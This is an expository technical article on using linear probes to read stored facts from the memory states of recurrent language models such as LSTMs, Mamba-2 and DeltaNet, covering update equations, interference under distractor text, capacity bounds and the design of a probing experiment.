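# Probing recurrent neural network memory states for stored facts across layers and distractor text

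## Recurrent memory and what a linear probe reads from it

A recurrent language model processes text one token (a word or part of one) at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size, so it has to compress what came before. To find out what the memory holds at a given moment, researchers copy its numbers and train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict some fact about the earlier text from those numbers alone.

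Suppose a prompt opens with the line "Nora Field: architect" and continues with three hundred tokens about canal locks. At the end of the canal passage, a researcher copies the model's memory and fits a probe, a classifier that uses only this memory to pick a profession from a list. The opening line is the *stored fact*, the information the model must carry forward. The name is its *key*, used to look the fact up, and the profession is its *value*, the part to recall. The canal passage is *distractor text*, and the *distance* is the number of tokens between the end of the fact and the point where the researcher copies the memory. If the probe beats chance on prompts that weren't used to fit it, the profession is *decodable*.

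A probe's success is evidence of memory for the prompt only if the fact has to come from the prompt. A language model also stores knowledge in its weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay the same for every prompt. If the line were "Marie Curie: physicist", the name alone might call up the profession, and a probe could succeed even if the model had kept nothing about the word "physicist". *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) prevents this by generating names with a software library and drawing each profession uniformly at random from a fixed list of 20. Nothing in the weights can predict these pairings, so a probe with no information about the prompt should be right about one time in twenty.

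### The recurrent state and the residual stream

A language model is a stack of *layers*. Each token enters the first layer as a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer adds its output to that vector. This running vector is the *residual stream*, and each token starts with a new one.

The *recurrent state* carries information along the text rather than between layers. Each recurrent layer has its own state, a fixed-size set of numbers that it updates at every token. In a purely recurrent model, "architect" can influence anything three hundred tokens later only through these states. *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2025) uses *h* for the residual stream and *s* for the state. Much of the literature on recurrent networks uses *h* for the state, so comparing probe scores across papers requires checking which of the two each paper probed.

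Paulo and colleagues also note that a block of Mamba, one of the newer recurrent designs, has two state tensors. One belongs to a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens, and the other belongs to the state-space layer, which carries information over longer distances. In the 8-billion-parameter model described below, the convolution spans four tokens, so its state cannot by itself carry a fact across a page of text. From here on, the state of a Mamba layer means the state-space tensor.

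### Three ways to update a memory

**The LSTM cell.** The long short-term memory network, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, stores one number per cell. At token *t* the layer computes

$$C_t = f_t \circ C_{t-1} + i_t \circ \tilde{C}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \circ \tanh(C_t)$$

where $C_t$ is the vector of cell contents, $\tilde{C}_t$ is the candidate new content (each entry between −1 and 1), and $\circ$ means multiplication entry by entry. The three remaining symbols are *gates*, numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes afresh at every token. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much old content survives, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much new content enters, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell shows in the readout $h_t$. The next token's gates depend on $h_t$, so the layer carries both $C_t$ and $h_t$ forward.

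Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, describe how one cell could hold one item across intervening words. When the item arrives, the forget gate goes to 0 to clear the cell, and the input gate goes to 1 to write the item. During the words that follow, the forget gate stays at 1 and the input gate at 0, so the cell's content stays the same. The output gate opens just before the item is used.

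**The selective state-space layer.** Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, start from a linear recurrence. For one channel of the layer, in the form that Yarden and colleagues give,

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^\top h_t, \qquad \bar{A}_t = e^{\Delta_t A}, \qquad \bar{B}_t = \Delta_t B_t$$

$x_t$ is the number entering the channel, $h_t$ is the state (a vector of *N* numbers for that channel), and $y_t$ is the readout. $A$ holds learned negative constants that are the same for every token. $B_t$ sets where in the state the input goes, and $C_t$, which is unrelated to the LSTM's cell contents, sets how the stored numbers are combined into the readout. "Selective" means that the layer computes $B_t$, $C_t$ and the positive number $\Delta_t$ from the current token.

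$\Delta_t$ is the gate. With $A=-1$, a value of 0.01 keeps about 99% of the old state and writes almost nothing, whereas a value of 3 keeps about 5% and writes strongly. Gu and Dao prove that the simplest case, with one stored number per channel, reduces to

$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$$

where $g_t$ lies between 0 and 1. An LSTM can write without erasing, because it has separate gates for the two operations. In this simple Mamba case a strong write is also a strong erasure. The full layer has a little more freedom, since a small $B_t$ can hold back a write on its own.

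**The matrix memory with the delta rule.** DeltaNet, which Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber introduced in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021), stores a matrix that works as a lookup table. At each token the layer computes a key vector $k_t$, a value vector $v_t$ and a query vector $q_t$, then updates the matrix $S$ and reads from it:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t \left(v_t - S_{t-1}^\top k_t\right)^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

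The term $S_{t-1}^\top k_t$ is the value the matrix currently returns for this key. The layer subtracts it from the new value and writes only the difference, scaled by a write strength $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1. For example, if the memory returns 4 for the key (1, 0) and the layer writes 7 under the same key, a purely additive rule leaves a memory that returns 11. The delta rule leaves one that returns 7 with $\beta=1$ and 5.5 with $\beta=0.5$. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) points out that writing a pair the memory already holds changes nothing. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, describe the same update as one step of gradient descent on the squared error between the value the matrix returns and the value it should return, so in that sense the model fits a small regression while it processes the prompt.

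Most current models add a retention gate. *STEPQuant* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which the layer multiplies the old matrix by a gate $D_t$ before looking up the key and writing the difference. Gated DeltaNet uses one gate value per head (a head is one of several independent memories inside a layer), while Kimi Delta Attention uses a separate value for each row of the matrix. Setting $D_t$ to the identity gives plain DeltaNet. Some papers, including *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026), write the matrix transposed, with keys along the columns. This reorders the numbers a probe receives but doesn't affect its score.

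The word "key" has two meanings here. The key of the stored fact is the name Nora Field, whereas the layer computes a key vector $k_t$ at every token, including commas. When the model reaches "architect", the layer can store the profession under the name only if the residual stream at that token already contains information about the name, which a lower layer or the short convolution must have put there. The equations don't guarantee an entry with the name as its key and the profession as its value, which is a reason to probe the whole state before looking for the fact at a particular address.

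### How big the state is, and how little of it comes out

Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, trained and released an 8-billion-parameter model built on Mamba-2, a faster refinement of the Mamba layer from Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*. It has 56 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. Each layer has 128 heads, and each head stores a matrix of 64 by 128 numbers, so the state of a single layer comes to

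$$128 \times 64 \times 128 = 1{,}048{,}576$$

numbers. That is 256 times the width of the residual stream, and over all 56 layers it adds up to about 58.7 million. In Mamba-2 every head has one gate value per token, which acts on its whole matrix. Peng and colleagues put Mamba-2 and the delta-rule models into a common notation, where the Mamba-2 update is a decayed matrix plus the product of a value and a key. $B_t$ plays the part of the key, $x_t$ that of the value, and $C_t$ that of the query.

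At each token, a head reduces its 8,192 stored numbers to a readout of 64 numbers that depends on the current query. While the model processes the canal passage, its queries probably retrieve little about Nora Field. Her profession could therefore remain intact in the state without appearing in the readout or in the residual stream, which receives the readout. If a probe on the residual stream fails to find her profession at that token, this is only weak evidence that a probe on the state would also fail.

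### What a linear probe computes

A *linear probe* predicts a label from a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, give the standard form:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W s + b)$$

Here the vector $s$ is the state of one layer, flattened into a list of numbers. $W$ has one row of weights for each possible answer, $b$ has one constant for each, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The probe's answer is the profession with the highest probability. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, not the language model. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without changing it. With 20 professions and the state size given above, $W$ contains nearly 21 million weights for each layer.

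A two-dimensional example shows how such a probe works. Suppose the state consists of two numbers, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and the stored fact is one of two professions. Over several prompts, the architect states are (2, 1), (5, 4) and (8, 7), and the lawyer states are (1, 2), (4, 5) and (7, 8). Neither number alone separates the professions, because its values overlap between the two groups. The weighted sum $s_1 - s_2$ separates them, since it equals +1 for every architect and −1 for every lawyer. A new state at (6, 5.2) gives +0.8. Because this is positive, the probe classifies the state as "architect".

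If the architects instead sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the lawyers at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the profession can still be recovered, because multiplying the two coordinates gives +1 for architects and −1 for lawyers. But no straight line separates the groups, so no linear probe can classify all four points correctly. A low score therefore does not establish whether the fact is gone or is present in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

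A probe's score always depends on both how much information is present and how conveniently the network has arranged it. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion and a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information as the picture, but a person can't use them to tell whether there is a lion. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, their probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the top, although no layer can add information about the image that the layer below lacked. The error fell because the deeper layers put the information in a format the probes could use more easily.

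### Early probes of LSTM memory

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to 2015 studies of word embeddings, followed in 2016 by work on the hidden states of a recurrent translation system. Alain and Bengio proposed the layer-by-layer version that same year and tested it only on image networks. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, studied recurrent networks that solved nested arithmetic expressions. They trained "diagnostic classifiers" on the hidden states to test hypotheses about what the networks tracked at each step.

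The natural-language counterpart was grammatical number. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the model has to carry "plural" from *keys* to *are*, past *cabinet*, a noun whose number differs from the subject's. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, called such nouns attractors. They trained an LSTM with 50 units, together with a classifier on its final state, to predict the number of the upcoming verb. The classifier was not yet a probe in the present sense, since the network learned the task along with it, but the main result has held up. Distance alone had little effect, and with no nouns in between, accuracy stayed steady for gaps of up to 15 words. Attractors raised the error rate, which was 0.83% overall, to 17.6% when there were four of them.

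Linzen and colleagues also found that an LSTM trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the hard cases. Gulordava and colleagues overturned that finding in 2018. Their next-word LSTMs tracked agreement well in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian, according to the review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020). It was still unclear where in the network the information was stored.

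Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, took the English model from that work, which has two layers of 650 units, and fitted separate probes to the memory cell, the hidden output and each of the three gates in both layers. On sentences where the model gave the correct verb the higher probability, the memory cell probe averaged 76% accuracy in the first layer and 91% in the second, against a chance level of 50%. On sentences where the model gave the wrong verb the higher probability, the averages were 58% and 65%. The gap was already present at the subject, before any attractor, so part of the failure came from how the model encoded the information rather than how it retained it.

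Giulianelli and colleagues then trained a probe at each position in the sentence and tested it at all the others. Probes from the subject's own position transferred poorly to later words, while probes from the middle of the sentence transferred well to one another. The network seems to have used one code when the noun arrived and another to hold on to it. A probe fitted right after a fact and applied three hundred tokens later is likely to have the same problem, because its score can collapse when the code changes, even if the fact is still stored. They also used their probes to shift the network's activations at the subject towards the right answer, which raised its accuracy on the original sentences from 78.1% to 85.4%. This was an early attempt to show that a network uses the information a probe reads, which a good probe score alone cannot establish.

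Lakretz and colleagues switched off units one at a time in the same model and found two that mattered far more than the rest for long-range agreement. In sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy", silencing unit 776 cut accuracy from 92.0% to 48.0%, about the level of guessing. Unit 988 played the corresponding role for singular subjects. The researchers then removed both units and trained a linear classifier on the remaining ones at the moment the subject appeared. The classifier still worked for several words, but at the second noun its area under the curve, for which 0.5 is chance, dropped to around zero. It was now reliably wrong because it predicted the number of the latest noun. This implies that, for the profession prompt, distractor text that mentions other professions can turn a probe for the stored fact into a probe for the last profession named.

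These studies do not settle the newer question. Grammatical number is a single bit, and training on text rewards a model for carrying it in almost every sentence. A profession from a list of 20 takes about 4.3 bits and is paired arbitrarily with a name, and the model may have to retain it for hundreds or thousands of tokens.

### Why the question came back

The question was much less urgent for some years because Transformers took over language modelling. Their attention layers keep an entry for every earlier token, so the model can look up "architect" directly however long the canal passage is, but this store grows with the text. Gu and Dao describe the trade-off in terms of compression. They argue that attention does not compress the context at all, whereas a recurrent model runs efficiently because its state is finite, but its quality is limited by what that state retains.

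Mamba and RWKV made recurrent models competitive again, in large part because researchers found ways to train them in parallel across a whole text. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) did the same for DeltaNet. Tests of these models' memory have given mixed results. Gu and Dao trained a two-layer Mamba on a toy recall task with sequences of 256 tokens, and it still answered perfectly on sequences of more than a million, so the gates can in principle preserve an item over very long sequences. Yet when Waleffe and colleagues gave their 8-billion-parameter models a phone book and asked for one number, both Mamba and Mamba-2 did worse than a Transformer trained on the same data. A wrong answer could have several causes. The model may never have written the number into its state, later text may have weakened it through fading or interference, or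 the number may still be there but the final query fails to retrieve it. A probe on the state can help distinguish these cases.

Waleffe and colleagues built a hybrid model with 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 feed-forward layers. A version extended to long contexts answered the phone-book task perfectly beyond 150,000 tokens, but the four attention layers may be enough to look the entry up directly, so a correct answer from a hybrid is poor evidence that its recurrent state held anything. Recurrent states do still matter in hybrids. When Yao and colleagues stored those of Qwen3.8-27B, a recent hybrid, at a coarse 4-bit precision, the model's average over seven reasoning benchmarks fell from 80.6% to 12.7%.

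Paulo and colleagues showed that probes designed for Transformers work on Mamba's residual stream, and they suggested exploring the recurrent state next. Yarden and colleagues looked for stored facts in that state by fitting a probe to the full state of every layer in the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2. They treat the probe's accuracy as only correlational evidence, since a model may never use the information a probe can read.

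## How intervening text weakens a stored fact

A recurrent layer can damage a stored fact in two ways as it processes more text. It can shrink the fact along with the rest of its state, and it can write new content that mixes with the fact during retrieval. The update equations largely determine how much damage each does, so a researcher can estimate this damage before fitting a probe.

### Unrolling a gated memory

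The simplest useful case is a matrix memory with one gate per token, as in a head of Mamba-2:

$$S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

The gate $a_t$ lies between 0 and 1. This matrix is the transpose of the one in the DeltaNet equation above, so a read with query $q$ is $S_t q$. Suppose the layer writes the fact at token 0, with key $k_0$ and value $v_0$, and then reads $n$ tokens of distractor text. Starting from an empty memory and applying the update repeatedly gives

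$$S_n = G_0\, v_0 k_0^\top + \sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i\, v_i k_i^\top, \qquad G_i = a_{i+1} a_{i+2} \cdots a_n$$

Each write survives in proportion to the product of all the gates that came after it, a rule that Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, also give for Mamba-2. If the key has length 1, reading with it returns

$$S_n k_0 = G_0\, v_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i\, (k_i \cdot k_0)\, v_i$$

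The first term is the profession, scaled down by every later gate. The sum is the interference that each later value adds to the answer, in proportion to the overlap $k_i \cdot k_0$ between its key and the fact's key. The overlap is 1 for identical keys and 0 for keys at right angles.

### One hundred later writes

In the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model, keys have 128 numbers. If the keys are random vectors of length 1, two of them overlap by zero on average, but the average *squared* overlap is 1/128. *SDG* (2026) uses an equivalent identity to analyse this kind of memory. If the values are also independent and equally long, the interference terms neither cancel nor reinforce one another on average, so their powers (squared lengths) simply add. The ratio of signal power to interference power is then

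$$\frac{G_0^2}{\tfrac{1}{128}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i^2}$$

Without decay, every $G_i$ is 1, and after 100 later writes the ratio of the fact's power to the interference power is 128/100 = 1.28. With a constant gate of 0.99, the fact's weight halves every 69 tokens. After 100 writes it has fallen to 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so the fact's power is 0.134. The interference power is 0.34, which lowers the ratio to about 0.39.

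In this example, decay lowers the fact's ratio because it has acted on the fact a hundred times and on the latest distractor not at all. Decay helps recent facts in long texts. Without it, the interference keeps growing, and the ratio falls to 0.13 after 1,000 writes. With the 0.99 gate, the interference power never rises above 0.39, however long the text, so a fact ten tokens back keeps a ratio of about 2.1. But any fact more than about 46 tokens back falls below a ratio of 1. *On the Importance of Gating* (Tong, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this trade-off. If decay shrinks the state to 37% over $\tau$ tokens, and $\tau$ is small compared with the key width $d$, the greatest distance at which a model can keep its error below a fixed level grows in proportion to $\tau \log(d/\tau)$.

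Whether a stored fact can still be read at a ratio near 1 depends on what has to be read. Tong and colleagues' model stores a single label, plus or minus one. By their formula for the case without decay, a ratio of 1.28 gives an error rate of about 13%, and a ratio of 0.39 gives about 27%. In the Mamba-2 head, however, a value has 64 numbers. Random interference spreads over all 64 directions, and only the part that lies along the differences between professions can cause a mistake, which multiplies the effective ratio by 64. If 20 professions have value vectors in random directions, a reader that knows the key would still pick the right one about 99 times in 100 at a ratio of 0.39. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) uses a power ratio above 1 as its criterion for retrieval, which makes capacity proportional to key width alone. That criterion is far too strict for a choice among 20 labels,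 and the paper also notes that the margin needed depends on the readout.

Unlike a reader that knows the key, a linear probe uses the same weights for every prompt, while $k_0$ changes with the name. If the keys for different names had nothing in common, the term $v_0 k_0^\top$ would average to zero across names, and no fixed weighted sum could recover the profession. The probe therefore depends on some component that the keys share, perhaps one that marks a profession following a colon. However, the probe's constant term can cancel interference that is identical in every prompt, as it is when the same canal passage follows every fact and the fact doesn't alter what the layer writes during that passage. The ratios above apply only to distractor text that varies from prompt to prompt, which is one reason the choice of distractors matters.

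Random keys and equal writes are idealised assumptions, and *SDG* states that its calculations do not characterise the capacity of learned linear attention (the family of models with additive matrix memories like this one). Real keys are probably less spread out. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) reports that the states of pretrained models are effectively low-rank, with most of their content in a few directions, and relates this to the keys and values they store. If 128-number keys varied in only 32 directions, the average squared overlap would be 1/32, and 100 writes without decay would leave a ratio of 0.32 instead of 1.28.

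The strength of the writes can have the opposite effect, because a Mamba token that barely erases also barely writes. If the fact were written at full strength and each of the hundred distractor tokens at 1%, the ratio with the 0.99 gate would be about 3,900 rather than 0.39. Whether a fact survives the canal passage depends mostly on whether the layer has learned to write so little there.

### Why fading alone does not erase a fact

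Decay by itself only rescales the state. If the fact's weight has fallen to 0.37, a probe fitted at that distance can recover the original signal with weights 2.7 times as large. A falling gate product therefore doesn't prove that the fact has been forgotten.

A stored fact weakens because it becomes smaller relative to newer writes. This is clearer after a change of units that Hatamizadeh and colleagues use to speed up training, which divides the state at each token by the product of the gates so far. In the new units, the fact keeps a constant size and each new write enters larger than the one before. With a gate of 0.99, the hundredth write enters at 2.7 times the strength of the fact. The power ratio is still 0.39, since changing units can't affect it.

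Noise and finite precision also set a limit. White, Lee and Sompolinsky (2004), in *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks*, analysed a network of $N$ units that works like a delay line. At each step it moves every stored input one place along and shrinks it by a factor $\sqrt{\alpha}$. Without noise, a linear readout recovers the last $N$ inputs perfectly however strong the shrinkage, although the readout weight for an input $k$ steps back has to grow as $\alpha^{-k/2}$. With noise of variance $\varepsilon$ at each step, the quality of recall becomes

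$$m(k) = \frac{\alpha^k}{\alpha^k + \dfrac{\varepsilon}{1-\alpha}\left(1-\alpha^{k+1}\right)}$$

where 1 is perfect and 0 is no memory. For $\alpha = 0.98$, which shrinks the contents by about 1% per step, and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, recall is 0.97 at 100 steps but only 0.32 at 300. The noise is tiny compared with a fresh input, so it does almost no harm until the old input has shrunk to a similar size.

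A language model rounds its numbers as it processes a prompt, though it adds no random noise. The 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps each number to roughly one part in 256. With a gate of 0.99, a fact's contribution falls below 1/256 of its starting size after about 550 tokens. If newer writes have kept the state's entries at that starting size, the rounding error in any one entry can exceed what the fact adds to it. After 1,000 tokens, a probe would need weights about 23,000 times larger than at the start, and these would magnify the rounding errors too. Hatamizadeh and colleagues compute their decay values in 32-bit precision because small errors in each gate accumulate over the sequence.

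### Overwriting and repeated text under the delta rule

An additive memory never removes anything selectively. Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, describe interference between stored pairs as the main failure that newer designs, including the delta rule, try to fix. Take a memory that holds only the fact, and use the delta rule to write a new value $v$ under a key that overlaps with $k_0$ by an amount $c$. Reading with $k_0$ afterwards gives

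$$S k_0 = (1 - \beta c^2)\, v_0 + \beta c\, v$$

At full write strength, $\beta = 1$, a single later write has these effects:

| Overlap between the keys | Fact's weight, additive rule | Fact's weight, delta rule | New value's weight, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.09 (typical for random keys of width 128) | 1 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.9 |
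| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The more the keys overlap, the more completely the delta rule replaces the fact.

Repeated filler interferes more than varied filler in an additive memory without decay, but less under the delta rule. Suppose the distractor text is one token repeated 100 times, with the same key and value each time. In the additive memory, all 100 copies add in the same direction, so their interference has an average power of 10,000/128, or about 78, against 0.78 for 100 varied writes. Under the delta rule at full strength, the first copy stores the pair and the other 99 change nothing. Repeating a sentence with ten different keys also does little harm under this rule. Once the memory has stored all ten pairs, further repetitions have no effect, and the fact keeps on average 1 − 10/128, or 92%, of its weight.

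Real filler is more harmful than this for two reasons. First, a retention gate, as in Gated DeltaNet, fades the fact at every token, while each repetition of the filler restores the filler's own entry, so the fact still weakens relative to the filler. Second, identical tokens do not necessarily produce identical keys, because above the lowest layers the residual stream also carries information about the context, which differs from one repetition to the next.

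In a plain DeltaNet, varied text weakens a stored fact even though there is no forgetting gate. Each full-strength write under a random key removes on average 1/128 of the fact's remaining weight, which gives a half-life of 88 tokens. After 100 such writes, 46% of the weight remains and the interference power is 0.54, so the power ratio is about 0.38, almost the same as for the additive memory with a gate of 0.99. A lower write strength slows the loss, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the half-life is nearly 900 tokens. This loss would be enough to explain probe scores that fall with distance.

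Natural text lies between exact repetition and a collision of keys. A passage about canal locks reuses some words, but most of its keys should overlap little with the key of the profession. A sentence that names another person and another profession could weaken the stored fact much more, because its key may share the component that marks the fact as a profession. Two distractor passages of equal length can therefore have very different effects on the same model, and the average overlap hides this difference. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) separates the retrieval error of an additive memory into a part that shrinks as the memory grows and a part that is fixed by the overlap between the stored representations. A larger state would reduce only the first part.

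Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, tested the hardest version of this case. Small recurrent models read four key-value pairs, then decoy pairs that reused the same keys with new random values, and had to return the *original* value. A model that simply overwrites old values gives the wrong answer. One-layer models failed, and two-layer models that read from left to right solved the task in only one of ten training runs. When the researchers gradually lengthened the gap between the pairs and the query during training, nine of ten runs succeeded. A model can thus protect a fact from later writes under the same key, but it needs a second layer to distinguish the first mention from the decoys.

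### A ceiling on linear memory

The calculations so far follow one fact. A result from *reservoir computing* limits how much a state can hold over all distances at once. In reservoir computing, researchers leave a recurrent network with fixed, usually random connections and train only a linear readout, which is almost the same arrangement as a probe on a frozen language model. Herbert Jaeger proposed measuring the memory of such a network in 2002. The experimenter feeds it a stream of independent random numbers $u_t$ and, for every delay $\tau$, fits the best linear readout $y_\tau$ of the input from $\tau$ steps ago. The total memory capacity is the sum of the squared correlations. For a network with $N$ units,

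$$MC = \sum_{\tau} \mathrm{corr}^2\big(u_{t-\tau},\, y_\tau\big) \le N$$

as *A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers* (2018) restates the bound.

This is because independent inputs behave like perpendicular axes, one for each delay. The $N$ units span at most $N$ dimensions, and the squared correlation at a given delay measures how much of that delay's axis lies within the space they span. The squared correlations over all delays therefore add up to at most $N$. A network can recall $N$ inputs perfectly or many more inputs poorly, but once the total reaches $N$, improving recall at one delay worsens it at others.

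The argument assumes that the inputs are independent. If neighbouring inputs resemble one another, as words in a text do, recovering one gives partial information about the next, and the sum can exceed $N$. *Memory and forecasting capacities of nonlinear recurrent networks* (2020) extends the analysis to dependent inputs and nonlinear networks. Nonlinear units tend to score lower on this measure because they trade linear memory for nonlinear computation (*Contraction, Criticality, and Capacity*, 2025). The network may still hold information about the input in a form that a linear readout misses.

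For a Mamba-2 head with 8,192 numbers and values of 64 numbers each, the bound allows perfect recall of 8,192/64 = 128 independent values, which is also the largest number of keys that can be at right angles in 128 dimensions. A 300-token canal passage exceeds this limit, so no head can keep the full value of every token. But the bound does not determine which values the head must lose. One profession is a small part of the total, and a head could keep it indefinitely if it discarded enough of the rest.

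How a network spreads its capacity over delays depends on its connections. White and colleagues show that the sum equals $N$ without noise, and that noise lowers it. They also simulated a network of 400 units whose connections apply a random rotation to the state and shrink it slightly. With noise of variance 0.0001, it could recall inputs from furthest back at $\alpha = 0.98$. Some decay extended the useful memory because, with weaker decay, old inputs that no longer fitted into the 400 units interfered with newer ones.

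When noise enters at every step, the limit can be much tighter. *Memory traces in dynamical systems* (Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky, 2008) measures memory as the signal-to-noise ratio remaining in the state, relative to that of the input, summed over delays. The total is at most $N$ for any linear network, but exactly 1 for networks with *normal* connections, a class that includes networks in which each unit decays at its own rate. For units that saturate, the total cannot exceed $\sqrt{N}$. A layer like Mamba's, with a separate decay for each stored number, resembles the normal case, but its gates change with every token while the theory assumes fixed connections. The result is therefore a reason for caution about decaying memories, but it does not set a limit for Mamba.

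Estimation errors can also make a network's memory look worse than it is. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2024), in *Memory of Recurrent Networks*, point out that linear networks with random connections almost surely have the full capacity of $N$, yet many published simulations reported different values. They trace the discrepancy to numerical error, since some directions of the state carry so little variance that standard calculations cannot resolve them. A probe on a recurrent state may also miss an old fact whose trace has become very small. The capacity result also means that a network can retain a great deal without training, so an untrained model is an important baseline for any probe.

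### How many facts fit

The state needed for a given number of facts has a simple form, which Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, derive and test. In their task a model reads $N_f$ pairs of random tokens and must return the second token of a pair when the first appears again. They analyse a simplified one-layer Mamba with the gates and nonlinear functions removed, so that its state is the additive matrix memory described above. For large $N_f$ and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the probability of a correct answer to a single query is approximately

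$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{N_f}} - \sqrt{2\log V}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $N$ is the width of the keys and $D$ the width of the values. The quantity $N/N_f$ is the power ratio from the calculation without decay, and multiplying by $D$ accounts for the spread of interference over the value's directions, just as the factor of 64 did for the professions. The term $\sqrt{2\log V}$ is roughly the highest score that chance gives to any of the $V$ wrong answers.

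Recall reaches 50% when $ND = 2N_f \log V$, so the required state grows linearly with the number of facts but only logarithmically with the vocabulary. Doubling the number of facts doubles the required state, as does increasing the vocabulary from 1,000 tokens to a million. No update rule can improve on this growth at a fixed numerical precision, because storing $N_f$ arbitrary choices among $V$ tokens takes about $N_f \log_2 V$ bits. Koren and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for any recurrent model with a state of fixed size.

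Trained models followed the formula closely in tests with vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens and contexts of up to 4,000. A full Mamba layer, with its gates restored, fitted the same curve after the researchers adjusted one constant, and did somewhat better than the linear version. The linear model's state looked random, but when the researchers projected it back onto the vocabulary, they recovered a table with entries at the pairs from the prompt. This is good evidence that training can produce the sum of key-value products that the derivation depends on, at least in a model trained only on recall.

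Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, found nearly the same law in other designs. With a state of $S$ numbers, their models recalled about $S/32$ pairs at a vocabulary of 8,192 and $S/36$ at 32,768. The state needed per pair rose by about 12%, close to the 15% rise in the logarithm of the vocabulary. Accuracy declined smoothly as they added pairs, which fits growing interference better than a memory that suddenly fills up. They also trained single layers, of the size used in their 340-million-parameter language models, on 16,000-token contexts containing 4,096 pairs. A DeltaNet layer recalled 3,442 of the pairs and a plain linear attention layer recalled 3,018.

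At $S/36$, one layer of the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model, whose state holds 1,048,576 numbers, could store about 29,000 pairs. This is a large extrapolation from models trained specifically to recall, but it makes lack of space a poor explanation for losing one profession over a few hundred tokens.

Training is a more likely cause. Lindqvist and Orvieto report that ordinary language-model training did not reliably teach a linear-attention model to copy text from its context, although the model could do so after fine-tuning. Boesch and Wee found that small models could recall 32 pairs in a short sequence but scored at chance when they had to retrieve one of only four pairs after a stretch of distractors. Gradually increasing the distance during training raised accuracy from 2.1% to 100% without changing the architecture. Tong and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the gate. When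 strong decay weakens distant facts early in training, a model can first learn fixed associations in its weights and then take very long to learn retrieval from the prompt. When they fine-tuned pretrained Mamba models to choose among tools listed in the prompt, weakening the learned decay beforehand could improve performance, so a model's learned gates are not necessarily the best ones for keeping a fact.

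## Choosing the facts, the distractor text and the reading points

A layer with room for thousands of facts can still fail to retain one person's profession. A probe can help find out why, but only if the prompts prevent it from scoring well without decoding the profession from the layer's memory state.

### One design in detail

Suppose a researcher studies the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model with 15,000 prompts. Each prompt gives one invented person one of 20 professions, as in "Nora Field: architect", and continues with distractor text. For each prompt, the researcher copies the states of all 56 layers at eight distances from the fact: 0, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. The researcher then fits a separate probe for each layer and distance, 448 in total, on 12,000 prompts and tests them on the other 3,000. Yarden and colleagues used the same model and the same numbers of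 prompts and professions, but their prompts began with the question and surrounded the fact with other entries of the same kind.

The researcher draws each profession at random, independently of the name. Someone pairing them by hand, even with invented names, might make "Dr Helen Marsh" a surgeon more often than a plumber, and a probe could then do better than chance using the name alone.

Because the answer is always one of 20 professions, reading the fact is a classification task with a chance level of 5%. In their other experiments, Yarden and colleagues used ten-digit phone numbers, which have ten billion possible values. They switched to professions for the probe because a linear classifier needs many examples of each answer, and here it gets 600 per profession.

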